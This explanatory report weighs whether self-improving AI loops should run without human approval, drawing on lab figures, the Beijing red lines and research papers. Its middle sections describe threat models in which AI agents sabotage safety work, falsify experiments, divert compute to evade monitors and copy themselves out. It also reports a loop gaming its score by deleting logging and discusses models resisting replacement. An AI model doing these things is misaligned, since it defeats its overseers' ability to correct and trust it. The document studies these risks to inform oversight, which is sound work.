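# Should self-improving AI loops run unattended? Operator activation, default-off settings and audit

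## What is a self-improvement loop, and what does running one unattended mean?

A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which an AI system proposes a change to itself or to its successor, tests the changed version, and keeps or discards the change. In the smallest loops, a single program edits a page of its own instructions. The largest loops run inside the companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of their day), where AI agents write much of the code for the next model. An agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions, such as running code or issuing a refund, as well as produce text.

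A loop runs unattended when no person has to approve its start or its individual changes, though people may still read reports afterwards. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system and is accountable for it. Most of the argument about these loops is about how much an operator may leave to the software.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose an airline uses an agent to handle rebookings and refunds. The airline rents the underlying language model and cannot alter it, but it can alter the prompt, a page of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The airline decides to let the agent rewrite that page.

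The cycle starts with failures. Over a week, the airline's software collects forty conversations in which a customer with a cancelled flight asked for money back and got a voucher. The agent reads the transcripts and proposes adding a sentence to its prompt that tells it to offer cash whenever the airline has cancelled the flight. A copy of the agent with the new prompt then works through 200 stored conversations, and a program called the verifier checks whether each one ended with the right booking and the right payment. The agent got 150 conversations right with the old prompt and gets 161 right with the new one.

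An acceptance gate, the automatic rule that decides whether to keep a proposed change, compares the two scores and accepts the new prompt. The software deploys it to real customers and records what changed, why, on what evidence and by whose authority. If the airline keeps that record where the loop cannot alter it, the record is an audit trail. The old prompt stays on file so the airline can restore it if something goes wrong, which engineers call a rollback. The cycle then begins again with another week of failures.

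Nobody has read the new sentence yet. Suppose the agent had written "offer cash whenever the customer says the flight was cancelled", and none of the 200 stored conversations included a customer who lies. The score would still have risen, and because the acceptance gate can only respond to what the test contains, the airline would have started paying out on flights that took off on time.

### What a loop can change

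A prompt is among the mildest things a loop can edit, since anyone can read it and the airline can quickly restore the old version. Editing tools goes further. The agent might write itself a function that pays refunds directly instead of queuing them for a clerk. A loop can also edit the whole harness (many engineers say scaffold), which is the prompts, tools, memory and rules around a fixed model. An agent with access to its harness could change what it remembers between customers, how many attempts it makes at a problem, or how it checks its own work.

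A loop can also change the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. A change to them can shift behaviour in every conversation at once, without leaving a sentence that a manager could read and object to. In the most far-reaching case, the loop changes the code, data or training methods that a developer uses to build the next model, and any mistakes it makes reach every product that uses that model.

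This order ranks changes by how far they reach, which is at best a rough guide to how dangerous they are. A one-line prompt edit to an agent that can move money may do more harm within days than a weight update to a small research model ever will.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the harness to the workshop. A sharper tool lets the same hands reach further, but no rearrangement of the workshop makes the hands more dexterous. They put the point in mathematical form. Let V be the quality of the system's work on a scale from 0 to 1, V₀ its starting value, and η₁, η₂, η₃ and so on the gain from each round. Since V cannot pass 1, the gains have to satisfy

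η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V₀

The airline's agent started at 150 out of 200, or 0.75, so its future gains on that test cannot total more than 0.25 and must eventually shrink toward zero. A loop can avoid this only if there is no fixed ceiling, because gains that never fell below some positive constant c would eventually add up to more than any limit. For a system with frozen weights, the paper assumes a ceiling set by the best result those weights could produce with any harness the model could build.

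So far this is close to arithmetic, as the paper acknowledges. Its more interesting claim is that rewriting the harness can expand the set of changes the system can reach, even while the weights stay frozen. For example, an agent might write a script for isolating tests, reuse it in later rounds, and so make repairs it previously had no way to check. If that is right, freezing the model guarantees that improvement eventually levels off, but not that behaviour stays steady until then. An auditor who checks only for retraining would then miss the change.

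It remains a hypothesis. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues describe an experiment that would test it by holding the model fixed and adding harness capabilities one at a time, but they did not run it. They observed a coding agent revising its own fixes to 55 real software issues over four rounds, and the gain from each extra round shrank toward zero. However, the amount of code that human programmers changed from one commit to the next declined in much the same way before AI tools existed, so a loop's gains leveling off does not show that it has hit a ceiling. The mathematics also does not give the ceiling's height, which could be high enough to worry about with a strong enough model.

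### Who has to act, and when

An operator can involve people in the cycle to four different degrees, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens when the responsible manager goes on holiday.

If a person only starts the loop, the manager switches it on, sets a limit of fifty rounds and leaves, and the loop runs all fifty. If a person approves each change, the loop proposes one new sentence and waits until the manager comes back. If the loop calls a person only for exceptions, most changes go live during the holiday, and the few that trigger a rule, such as any edit that mentions refunds above $500, wait in a queue. If nobody is involved, the loop starts itself whenever failures pass some threshold, and the manager finds out only by reading the log.

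An operator gate is a point that the loop cannot pass until an authorised person acts. If a person must approve each change, every cycle has a gate. If a person only has to start the loop, the only gate is at the beginning, and the loop runs unattended after that. Permission to start and permission to continue are separate, and an operator can grant either without the other.

Frontier laboratories already start loops on narrow problems and leave them to run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with each release of its Claude models. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached about three times the original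 speed. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times the original speed.

In a more open-ended trial the same month, Anthropic gave a group of agents a problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents devised and ran every experiment themselves. Over 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of roughly $18,000, they closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed about 23% in a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

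Bringing in people only for exceptions is also an established practice, though the best-documented case concerns agents' actions at work rather than changes to a model. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checks each action before it happens. A separate system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags around 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

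Whether a system runs unattended is separate from whether it improves itself. The airline's agent is unattended when it answers customers at three in the morning, but with a fixed prompt it does not improve itself. If the same agent improves itself and a manager signs off every edit, it is attended. People who worry about "autonomous AI" often have only one of these properties in mind, and a rule written for one can miss the other.

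### From proofs to test scores

The idea is much older than the software. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

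Good offered no mechanism, but in 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one, the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. This program holds a formal description of itself, its surroundings and its goal, and searches for mathematical proofs about its own code. It makes a rewrite only when it finds a proof that the rewrite will serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and searching on. The proof is the acceptance gate, so if the formal description is accurate, no harmful rewrite gets through. However, almost nothing worth knowing about a real program in a real setting can be proved this way, and nobody has made the approach practical.

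Today's systems drop the proof requirement and keep changes that perform well in tests. The best-known is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025. As *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the system begins with one coding agent, which produces a modified version of its own code. The system scores the new version on coding tasks and adds successful versions to an archive. Later rounds pick versions from this archive to modify. The underlying language model stays frozen, so only the harness improves.

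The Darwin Gödel Machine has one part that never changes, a human-written routine that reviews past results and sets what the agent works on next. The design also relies on the tests and self-rewriting both being coding tasks, so an agent that gets better at the tests tends to get better at rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the tests were in poetry, improving at them would not necessarily make the agent better at rewriting its own code.

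Their hyperagents remove the restriction. A hyperagent is one editable program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which makes the modifications and can also rewrite itself. The meta agent is given the code's location, earlier test results and the number of rounds remaining, and it can change any part of the code. Every tested version enters the archive, including mediocre ones. The system picks parents at random, with odds that rise with a version's score and fall with the number of working offspring it already has, so a weak version may still become a useful ancestor.

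The hyperagents matched the Darwin Gödel Machine on a coding benchmark and beat it at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. They also built themselves a persistent memory and a way of tracking their own performance. These features carried over to a new task, and meta agents that had developed on papers and robots went on to produce better graders of olympiad mathematics. This is some evidence that the system was improving its ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the process speeds itself up without limit, and in their main experiments the loop could not change the model, the tasks, the scoring or the choice of parents.

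The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments also ran in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with human oversight. But the cycle doesn't include a step where a person approves each version. In place of that approval, it relies on tests and the sandbox for safety. Tests are a weaker safeguard than proofs. In one experiment, the system raised its score by removing the logging that the score depended on.

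### How far the frontier laboratories have got

Recursive self-improvement is the usual name for a loop in which each version is better at producing the next, and in the strict sense it involves no human direction. Companies define the term differently, according to an explainer in Mint. Some count any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others count only a process that AI runs entirely by itself. Engineers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, which meets the loose definition, but nobody has reported a loop that meets the strict one.

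The published figures mostly fall somewhere between the two. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's engineers still supplied the goals and reviewed the results, so Claude could have written most of the code while making only a small share of the decisions.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories publish how much of their research and development AI performs, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. Mint reported that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means level four on the research group Epoch AI's scale from zero to five, where someone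 gives the AI a broad instruction and the AI does most of the job under human supervision. At level five, the AI would find the problem, work out what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution with no human involved. Anthropic found no level-five work in any area it measured.

So the 26% is supervised work, not the share of Anthropic's research that runs unattended. How closely it is supervised is less clear, because the definition does not specify whether the supervisor must approve a result before anyone uses it. People seem to be present for much of the work. Anthropic's agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, which is why some in the industry regard the person as the bottleneck.

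In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as still working under human supervision. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. But more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. People set the priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

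Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, surveyed the field in October and found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. This finding does not cover undisclosed systems. They also found no systematic reporting on how much of the work AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas. Outsiders therefore rely largely on what each company has chosen to count and publish.

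The main exception is a study by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from August to October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Yet Anthropic's researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants. In a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that the pace could by default accelerate further.

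Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. If the estimate is roughly right, though, a laboratory can double its speed with people involved throughout, so a loop can be fast without running unattended.

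How long people will stay involved is uncertain and depends partly on what developers intend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's numbers implies full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" at xAI, which makes the Grok models. Mint reports that he expected full automation there perhaps by the end of the year and no later than 2027.

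## Why do some hold that no AI should improve itself without human approval?

Musk spoke of people dropping out of the loop as something already under way, but others want a rule against it. One of the earliest such rules, and still one of the strictest, comes from a two-day meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where Chinese and Western scientists agreed on several things that no AI system should be able to do. The first item listed in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is copying or improving itself without "explicit human approval and assistance".

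The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is a series of meetings that began in 2023. Its website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists more than twenty people who signed in Beijing. They include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, as well as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, the philosopher Toby Ord and the Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. A few held senior jobs in industry, including the chief executive of the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind is on the list. According to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm.

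The wording is stricter than it looks. It concerns what a system is able to do, so a developer would break the rule by building a system that could improve itself without approval, even if it never did. The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so it applies to a model that builds its successor. "Assistance" seems to require that a person take part in the work as well as approve it. The signatories also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show by testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof that their systems will comply.

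But the sentence doesn't specify how much one approval covers. If the airline's manager approves fifty rounds and goes on holiday, a strict reader would say that no person has approved the forty-ninth change, since nobody knew what it would be when the manager signed.

Some later appeals are narrower. In September 2026, Bengio called for a ban on *fully autonomous* recursive self-improvement, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. Two months earlier, a declaration from a meeting in Rome opposed fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. A loop that someone watches and can stop might satisfy the Rome wording, but the Beijing wording requires a person's approval.

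### What could go wrong inside a laboratory

The short Beijing statement doesn't explain in detail how self-improvement would lead to harm. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain this. The paper came out of a workshop of 20 people from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking, and several of its authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS. It separates the dangers of handing research to AI agents from the dangers of the faster research that may follow.

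One danger of handing this work to AI agents is sabotage. An agent whose goals differ from those its developers intended might undermine safety work to keep anyone from finding out. It could slip dangerous knowledge or goals into the training data it generates for the next model. It could falsify a safety experiment, or add bugs that delay one. If it grades another model's behaviour, it could fail to report what it sees. A rogue employee could cause similar harm through the same agents.

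The paper also describes unauthorised internal deployment, where agents divert computing power meant for experiments to their own purposes, such as finding ways to evade the monitors or copying themselves to new machines. They might also compromise the servers, so that staff no longer know what code is running. The paper compares this to Stuxnet, malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists.

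When AI improves quickly, safety measures and government oversight fall behind what the systems can do, a problem Clymer and colleagues call adaptation lag. At the time they wrote, the American and British AI institutes assessed models only before public release and had no way to track those a company used internally. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought Research says that going slowly matters most while the most extreme risks are emerging, and that automated research would speed up that period.

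The other danger of speed is proliferation, through theft or through a model copying itself out of the company. A stolen model that can improve itself may become far more dangerous in the thief's hands, while one that cannot will stay as dangerous as it was or become less so as defences catch up. Clymer and colleagues admit that wider access could also strengthen defences and keep power from concentrating, but they favour caution until society has shown it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

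They set two thresholds, each with two safeguards that developers should have in place by the time they reach it.

| Threshold | How the paper defines it | What should be in place by then |
|---|---|---|
| Agents automate most internal research and engineering | Giving up the agents would cost a laboratory more productivity than laying off half its software engineers and researchers | Developers thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and assured to be safe; they have robust tools to detect agents misusing computing power |
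| Agents can dramatically accelerate progress toward catastrophic capabilities | Agents could get there quickly, for example within a year, with a handful of generically skilled people and less than 100 times the computing power of frontier training | Developers rapidly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks; their security can stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical software |

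"Catastrophic" here means severe enough to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The thresholds are not binding. The paper calls them communication tools and says that the second may never be reached.

The first may already be here. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. If code were a good measure of productivity, giving up the agents would slow progress far more than losing half the staff. METR's estimate makes the comparison closer. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, doing without AI would cut the pace from 2 to 1.2 times the old one, or by 40%. It's hard to say whether laying off half the researchers would slow progress more than that. Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that most safety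 practices take over two years to prepare, and less than two years have passed since then.

The paper starts from the Beijing red line, but none of its four recommendations calls for human approval, and it acknowledges that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Its first recommendation is that developers should fully understand the safety-critical details and not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. This helps supply a criterion, because someone who understands a change that well can meaningfully approve it.

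*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes the alternative, in which people no longer follow what is going on but let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding on bail who sees that software has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, an engineer is unlikely to overrule a far more capable system's assessment that its successor is safe. How often reviewers catch bad changes is an empirical question, but on this argument a rule requiring human approval must also require reviewers to refuse any change they don't understand.

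### The case against closing the loop

Gordon Worley's essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* makes a more general argument, borrowed from control theory, the engineering study of feedback. An open-loop system, such as a toaster on a timer, carries out its plan whatever the results, while a closed-loop system, such as a thermostat, adjusts to its results. An open-loop paperclip machine cannot respond when output falls, so a person has to improve it and can first consider whether the improvement is a good idea. Worley compares this to a nuclear arsenal that launches only when a person makes the final decision, rather than automatically.

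Worley therefore proposes a moratorium on autonomous systems that have no human in the loop, especially AI that improves itself or trains other AI. Worley guesses, without giving a calculation, that this "perhaps makes us 20% safer". If that means cutting the risk of catastrophe by a fifth, a 10% risk would fall to 8%.

Worley acknowledges several problems with the strict position. No real system is perfectly open-loop, and anyone can join two open-loop systems to make a closed one. A system may also be open at one level and closed at another, like a language model whose weights never change but whose memory does. In the same way, a harness can evolve around a frozen model. A closed-loop system might also be mistaken for an open one until it is too late to control. Finally, people keep improving open-loop systems, so a person and a machine together still form a closed loop, which can also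 lead to a dangerous outcome. This last problem seems to me the hardest for the strict position.

One reader of the essay objected that factories have run closed-loop controllers, some with neural networks inside, since the mid-1990s. Engineers keep them safe by limiting how far and how fast each setting may move. This is a good objection to a ban on all feedback loops, but a weaker one to a ban on unattended self-improvement. A factory controller adjusts a valve within limits that people set, while a loop that can rewrite its own code may be able to change its limits.

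### How small faults add up

The strict position also has an argument from arithmetic. Suppose each change a loop keeps has a 1% chance of containing a fault that nobody notices. The 1% is only an illustration. If the faults are independent, meaning that one change's being faulty tells you nothing about the next, then the chance that all of n changes are sound is

(1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If each change independently has a 1% chance of introducing a fault, the chance that all 50 changes are sound is about 60%. If a person reviews every change and catches four faults in five, the chance of an unnoticed fault falls to 0.2% per change, and the chance that all 50 are sound rises to about 90%. A second reviewer who independently catches four in five of the remaining faults would raise it to 98%.

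| Chance that every change is sound | 10 changes | 50 changes | 250 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 90% | 60% | 8% |
| One reviewer who catches four faults in five | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| Two independent reviewers | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

With one reviewer, the loop can make about five times as many changes before it reaches the same odds. The reviewer matters more the faster the loop runs, because 50 changes take seven weeks at one a day but five hours at ten an hour.

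Independence is a strong assumption, and real faults probably cluster. If one misunderstanding by the model caused every fault, the 50 changes would be either all sound or all faulty, and the chance that all were sound would be 99%. In the opposite case, where no two faults occur in the same run, that chance would be 50%. Both cases average half a fault per run. Clustering makes a clean run more likely but a bad run much worse, since all 50 changes are then faulty.

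An early change can also weaken the test, as when the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the logging that its score depended on, and later faults will then get through more easily. The 60% figure stays the same because it counts only runs with no first fault, but the other 40% of runs get worse. Reviewers may also share a blind spot. If the second reviewer misses exactly what the first one missed, the figures in the bottom row of the table will be the same as those in the middle row.

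The case for requiring human approval is weaker if faults get repaired. The calculation measures the chance that a fault ever got in, but an operator may care more about whether one is there now. If someone finds and fixes every fault within ten further changes, only the last ten changes can contain a live fault. An unreviewed loop is then sound at the end of its run 90% of the time, about the same as a reviewed loop that never repairs anything.

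The force of the compounding argument depends largely on what damage a fault can do before anyone fixes it. The airline can restore its old prompt and write off the refunds it should not have paid, so the argument gives it a reason to invest in repair at least as much as in review. A frontier laboratory cannot recall stolen weights, and it may never find a fault that an agent has deliberately hidden. The argument is therefore a much better reason for the laboratory to require human approval before each change.

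### Can anyone write the rule down?

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. One professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". But the group disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems with them.

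The first problem was how to specify a red line. A forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. A benchmark score is easy to check, but a harmless system could exceed the threshold and a dangerous one could fall below it. "Autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the danger, but nobody knows quite how to measure it. One participant pointed out that even a compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, does some optimising.

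Enforcement was another concern. A researcher at a frontier company called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought it would require unjustifiable surveillance. Of the 25, 17 expected companies or governments to keep their most capable research systems increasingly to themselves, so outsiders might not know there was anything to verify. Timing was also a worry, because a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would do nothing. Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting on how much research AI is doing.

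The sample was not random. The researchers invited 182 people, and the 25 who agreed may well have been those most interested in the subject. Field and colleagues could also ask directly about a treaty against AI systems copying or improving themselves autonomously, but they give no separate count of the answers.

An approval rule handles the specification problem better than most red lines do, because it doesn't require measuring how capable a system is. An inspector can check whether the software is able to deploy a change without an authorised person's key. But the rule still needs a definition of "change". A definition that covered every edit to the harness would require the airline's manager to approve even a one-word change to a prompt, while one that covered only retraining would let an agent write itself a new tool for paying refunds without approval.

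Agreeing on when to give approval may be harder still. At an event Conitzer attended in October 2026, a working group tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member declined to take part because they could not imagine any reasonable list. The others listed conditions in a spreadsheet, from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity. Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were picturing different outcomes. Some had in mind a stronger version of today's AI, and others a system that runs factories and robots. A third possibility was AI that thinks in terms people cannot grasp. In that case, people could no more judge a request for approval than a dog could judge whether its family should move to Japan or Turkey.

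Some also worry that a developer who waits for approval will lose to one who doesn't. Conitzer models this as a game between two developers. Starting the self-improvement process brings a benefit of 1 to the developer who starts it and an expected harm of r to both. A developer who starts alone gets 1 − r and leaves the other with −r. If both start, each gets 1 − 2r. Whatever the other does, starting changes a developer's own result by 1 − r. When r is below ½, both developers are better off if both start than if neither does. When r is between ½ and 1, each still improves its own result by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had, which is the prisoner's dilemma. When r is above 1, even a purely selfish developer does better by not starting.

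That assumes the two risks add together. If one such process would already do all the possible damage, a second adds nothing, so a developer who is sure the other will start may as well start too, however large r is. But when r is above 1, two developers who each expect the other to hold back will both hold back. A shared approval rule could therefore do a lot of good just by changing what each expects of the other. Nobody knows r, though it is presumably close to zero for the airline's prompt.

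### Would a capable system decline to improve itself?

If AI systems had no wish to improve themselves, the rule might be unnecessary. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this is likelier than most people assume. People worry about a more capable AI because its goals may differ from theirs and it may be able to get its way. A system considering whether to build a better version of itself would be in the same position. (Salib, a law professor, treats words like "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how such a system would act.)

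Copying the training objective into the successor would not solve this, because systems often learn goals that only resemble the objective. In one experiment that Salib cites, researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting all the keys, though it needed only half. A successor could likewise learn goals that differ from its maker's.

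Whether a system then pauses depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk, and to align an improved version with its current goals. If it can align a successor before it can recognise the risk, it improves without a pause. In the other orderings, it stops at some point and waits until it has solved alignment. Salib thinks that recognising the risk is the easiest of the three and alignment the hardest, so a pause is likely. He predicts that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were left to the AI systems.

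An AI system's reluctance to improve itself mostly doesn't prevent the improvement, because people start the loops. The airline's agent rewrites its prompt because the airline set it to do so, and Claude writes much of the code for its successors because Anthropic's staff give it the work. An acceptance gate would also tend to reject versions that held back, since they would score worse. Salib concedes that people might build dangerous AI without any help from AI. His argument is weakest for edits to prompts and tools, which need not change the goals that the system learned in training.

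If Salib is right that a model could have a reason to prevent its own replacement, that may even strengthen the case for human approval. If such a model were writing its replacement's code, it would have a motive to falsify experiments and plant bugs, which Clymer and colleagues warn about.

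## Why do others want the loop to run without a person?

Waiting for approval also does harm. The airline's new prompt got 11 more of the 200 stored conversations right than the old one. If the airline has 1,000 such conversations a day and the manager goes on holiday for two weeks before signing, about 770 customers will get a wrong booking or payment that the new prompt would have got right. Someone can accept that unreviewed changes do harm and still want the loop to run unattended if they think waiting does more harm.

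### How much a reviewer slows the loop

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the limit that a slow step puts on a fast process. Suppose one turn of a loop takes ten hours: nine for the software to write and test a change, and one for a person to review it. If the software becomes ten times faster, its nine hours shrink to 54 minutes, but the review still takes an hour. The whole turn now takes 1.9 hours, so it is 5.3 times faster rather than ten. In general, if a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

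1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p at 0.9, that factor can never exceed ten, however fast the software gets. The review takes up just over half of the 1.9-hour turn, and its share would rise to 92% if the software were a hundred times faster. These figures assume the reviewer is at their desk. A change that is ready at six on Friday evening may wait until nine on Monday morning, which adds 63 hours.

Anthropic reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck as its staff push more code through the company. Suppose an agent spends 80% of each session waiting for a person. If nothing else changed, even an infinitely fast agent would finish the session only 1.25 times sooner, while one that never had to wait would finish it five times sooner. (An engineer who runs several agents at once may not mind that one of them is idle, so the real gain would be smaller.)

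Some staff at the laboratories have already stopped reading much of the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes one OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code any more, and another who sees "really no choice" but to have one model read another's output. It also quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, who describes a series of steps in adopting AI and puts Anthropic on the third, "pushing toward 4". At the fourth, Claude starts most of the agents and people monitor by exception. Bodkin and colleagues think this is the wrong way to save time, because approving work without understanding it is meaningless.

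It's less clear that review is the main thing slowing the laboratories. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who use its most capable internal model told METR that AI made them around 12 times as productive, on average. Yet the company's models are improving only about twice as fast as before. If both figures were right, Amdahl's law would imply that about 45% of the original work had not sped up at all. But people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and some of that 45% must be time spent waiting for experiments to finish on scarce chips. Approval rules don't affect that wait. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

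### What loops have achieved on their own

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, left an AI agent running for two days to find faster ways to train a small language model. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) describes the simple setup, called AutoResearch. The agent has one file it can modify, one measurable score to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. It follows a page of plain-text instructions on what to do, what not to change and when to stop.

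The agent ran 700 experiments, or about one every four minutes, and found 20 improvements. Together they sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried the system overnight on company data and reported a 19% performance gain from 37 experiments. Nobody could have approved an experiment every four minutes, and there was little reason to, since a failed experiment on a toy model wastes a few minutes of computing.

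Karpathy expects every frontier laboratory to do the same at larger scale, with people "(optionally)" contributing at the edges. Critics replied that AutoResearch mostly rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for better model designs. Karpathy answered that those methods were far weaker because they had no language model to write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. More important for this report, the agent was tuning a much smaller model in 630 lines of code rather than changing itself.

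AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI, changes itself, at least at the level of the harness. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe its two loops in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. In the inner loop, a research agent works on problems such as training a model to hit a target. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite only if it raises the average score on data the research agent never sees. Every version gets the same budget, so none can score higher just by using more resources.

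Over eight days without human intervention, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks that the loop had not used for selection, including one in weather forecasting.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested whether an improved agent was better at running the outer loop, which would make the improvement compound. Over three runs each, the improved agent averaged 0.780 and the engineers' agent averaged 0.782. They call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. So AIDE² is good evidence that an unattended loop can match two years of engineering on a harness, but it doesn't show that the loop accelerates.

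It also suggests a quicker kind of approval, in which a person reviews only the rewrites that passed the test. That would have meant reading seven rewrites instead of 99. At an hour each, the reviews would add seven hours to a 192-hour run, or less than 4%. If each rewrite waited twelve hours for the reviewer, the waiting would add 44%, so most of the delay would come from the reviewer's absence. An hour may not be enough, though, because the researchers themselves find the resulting agents hard to interpret and cannot tell which parts of them matter.

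### Nine agents and an alignment problem

In an Anthropic trial, agents closed 97% of a performance gap after two researchers had closed 23%. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says Anthropic chose the problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. To imitate that, the company had a weak model train a stronger one and measured how much of the stronger model's ability came through. For example, if the weak model scores 60 and the strong one could score 80 after training on correct answers, a strong model that scores 75 after being trained by the weak one has closed three quarters of the gap.

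In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a research problem in parallel for five days. Each copy had its own sandbox, shared findings on a forum, and submitted answers to a remote server that returned a score. The agents did worse when people prescribed a workflow of planning, coding and testing, because the fixed steps kept them from trying a small experiment first. They also did worse with no direction, because they all drifted toward similar ideas. They did best when a person gave each one a vague starting point and no further guidance. This is some of the most direct evidence for having a person start the loop and then leave it alone.

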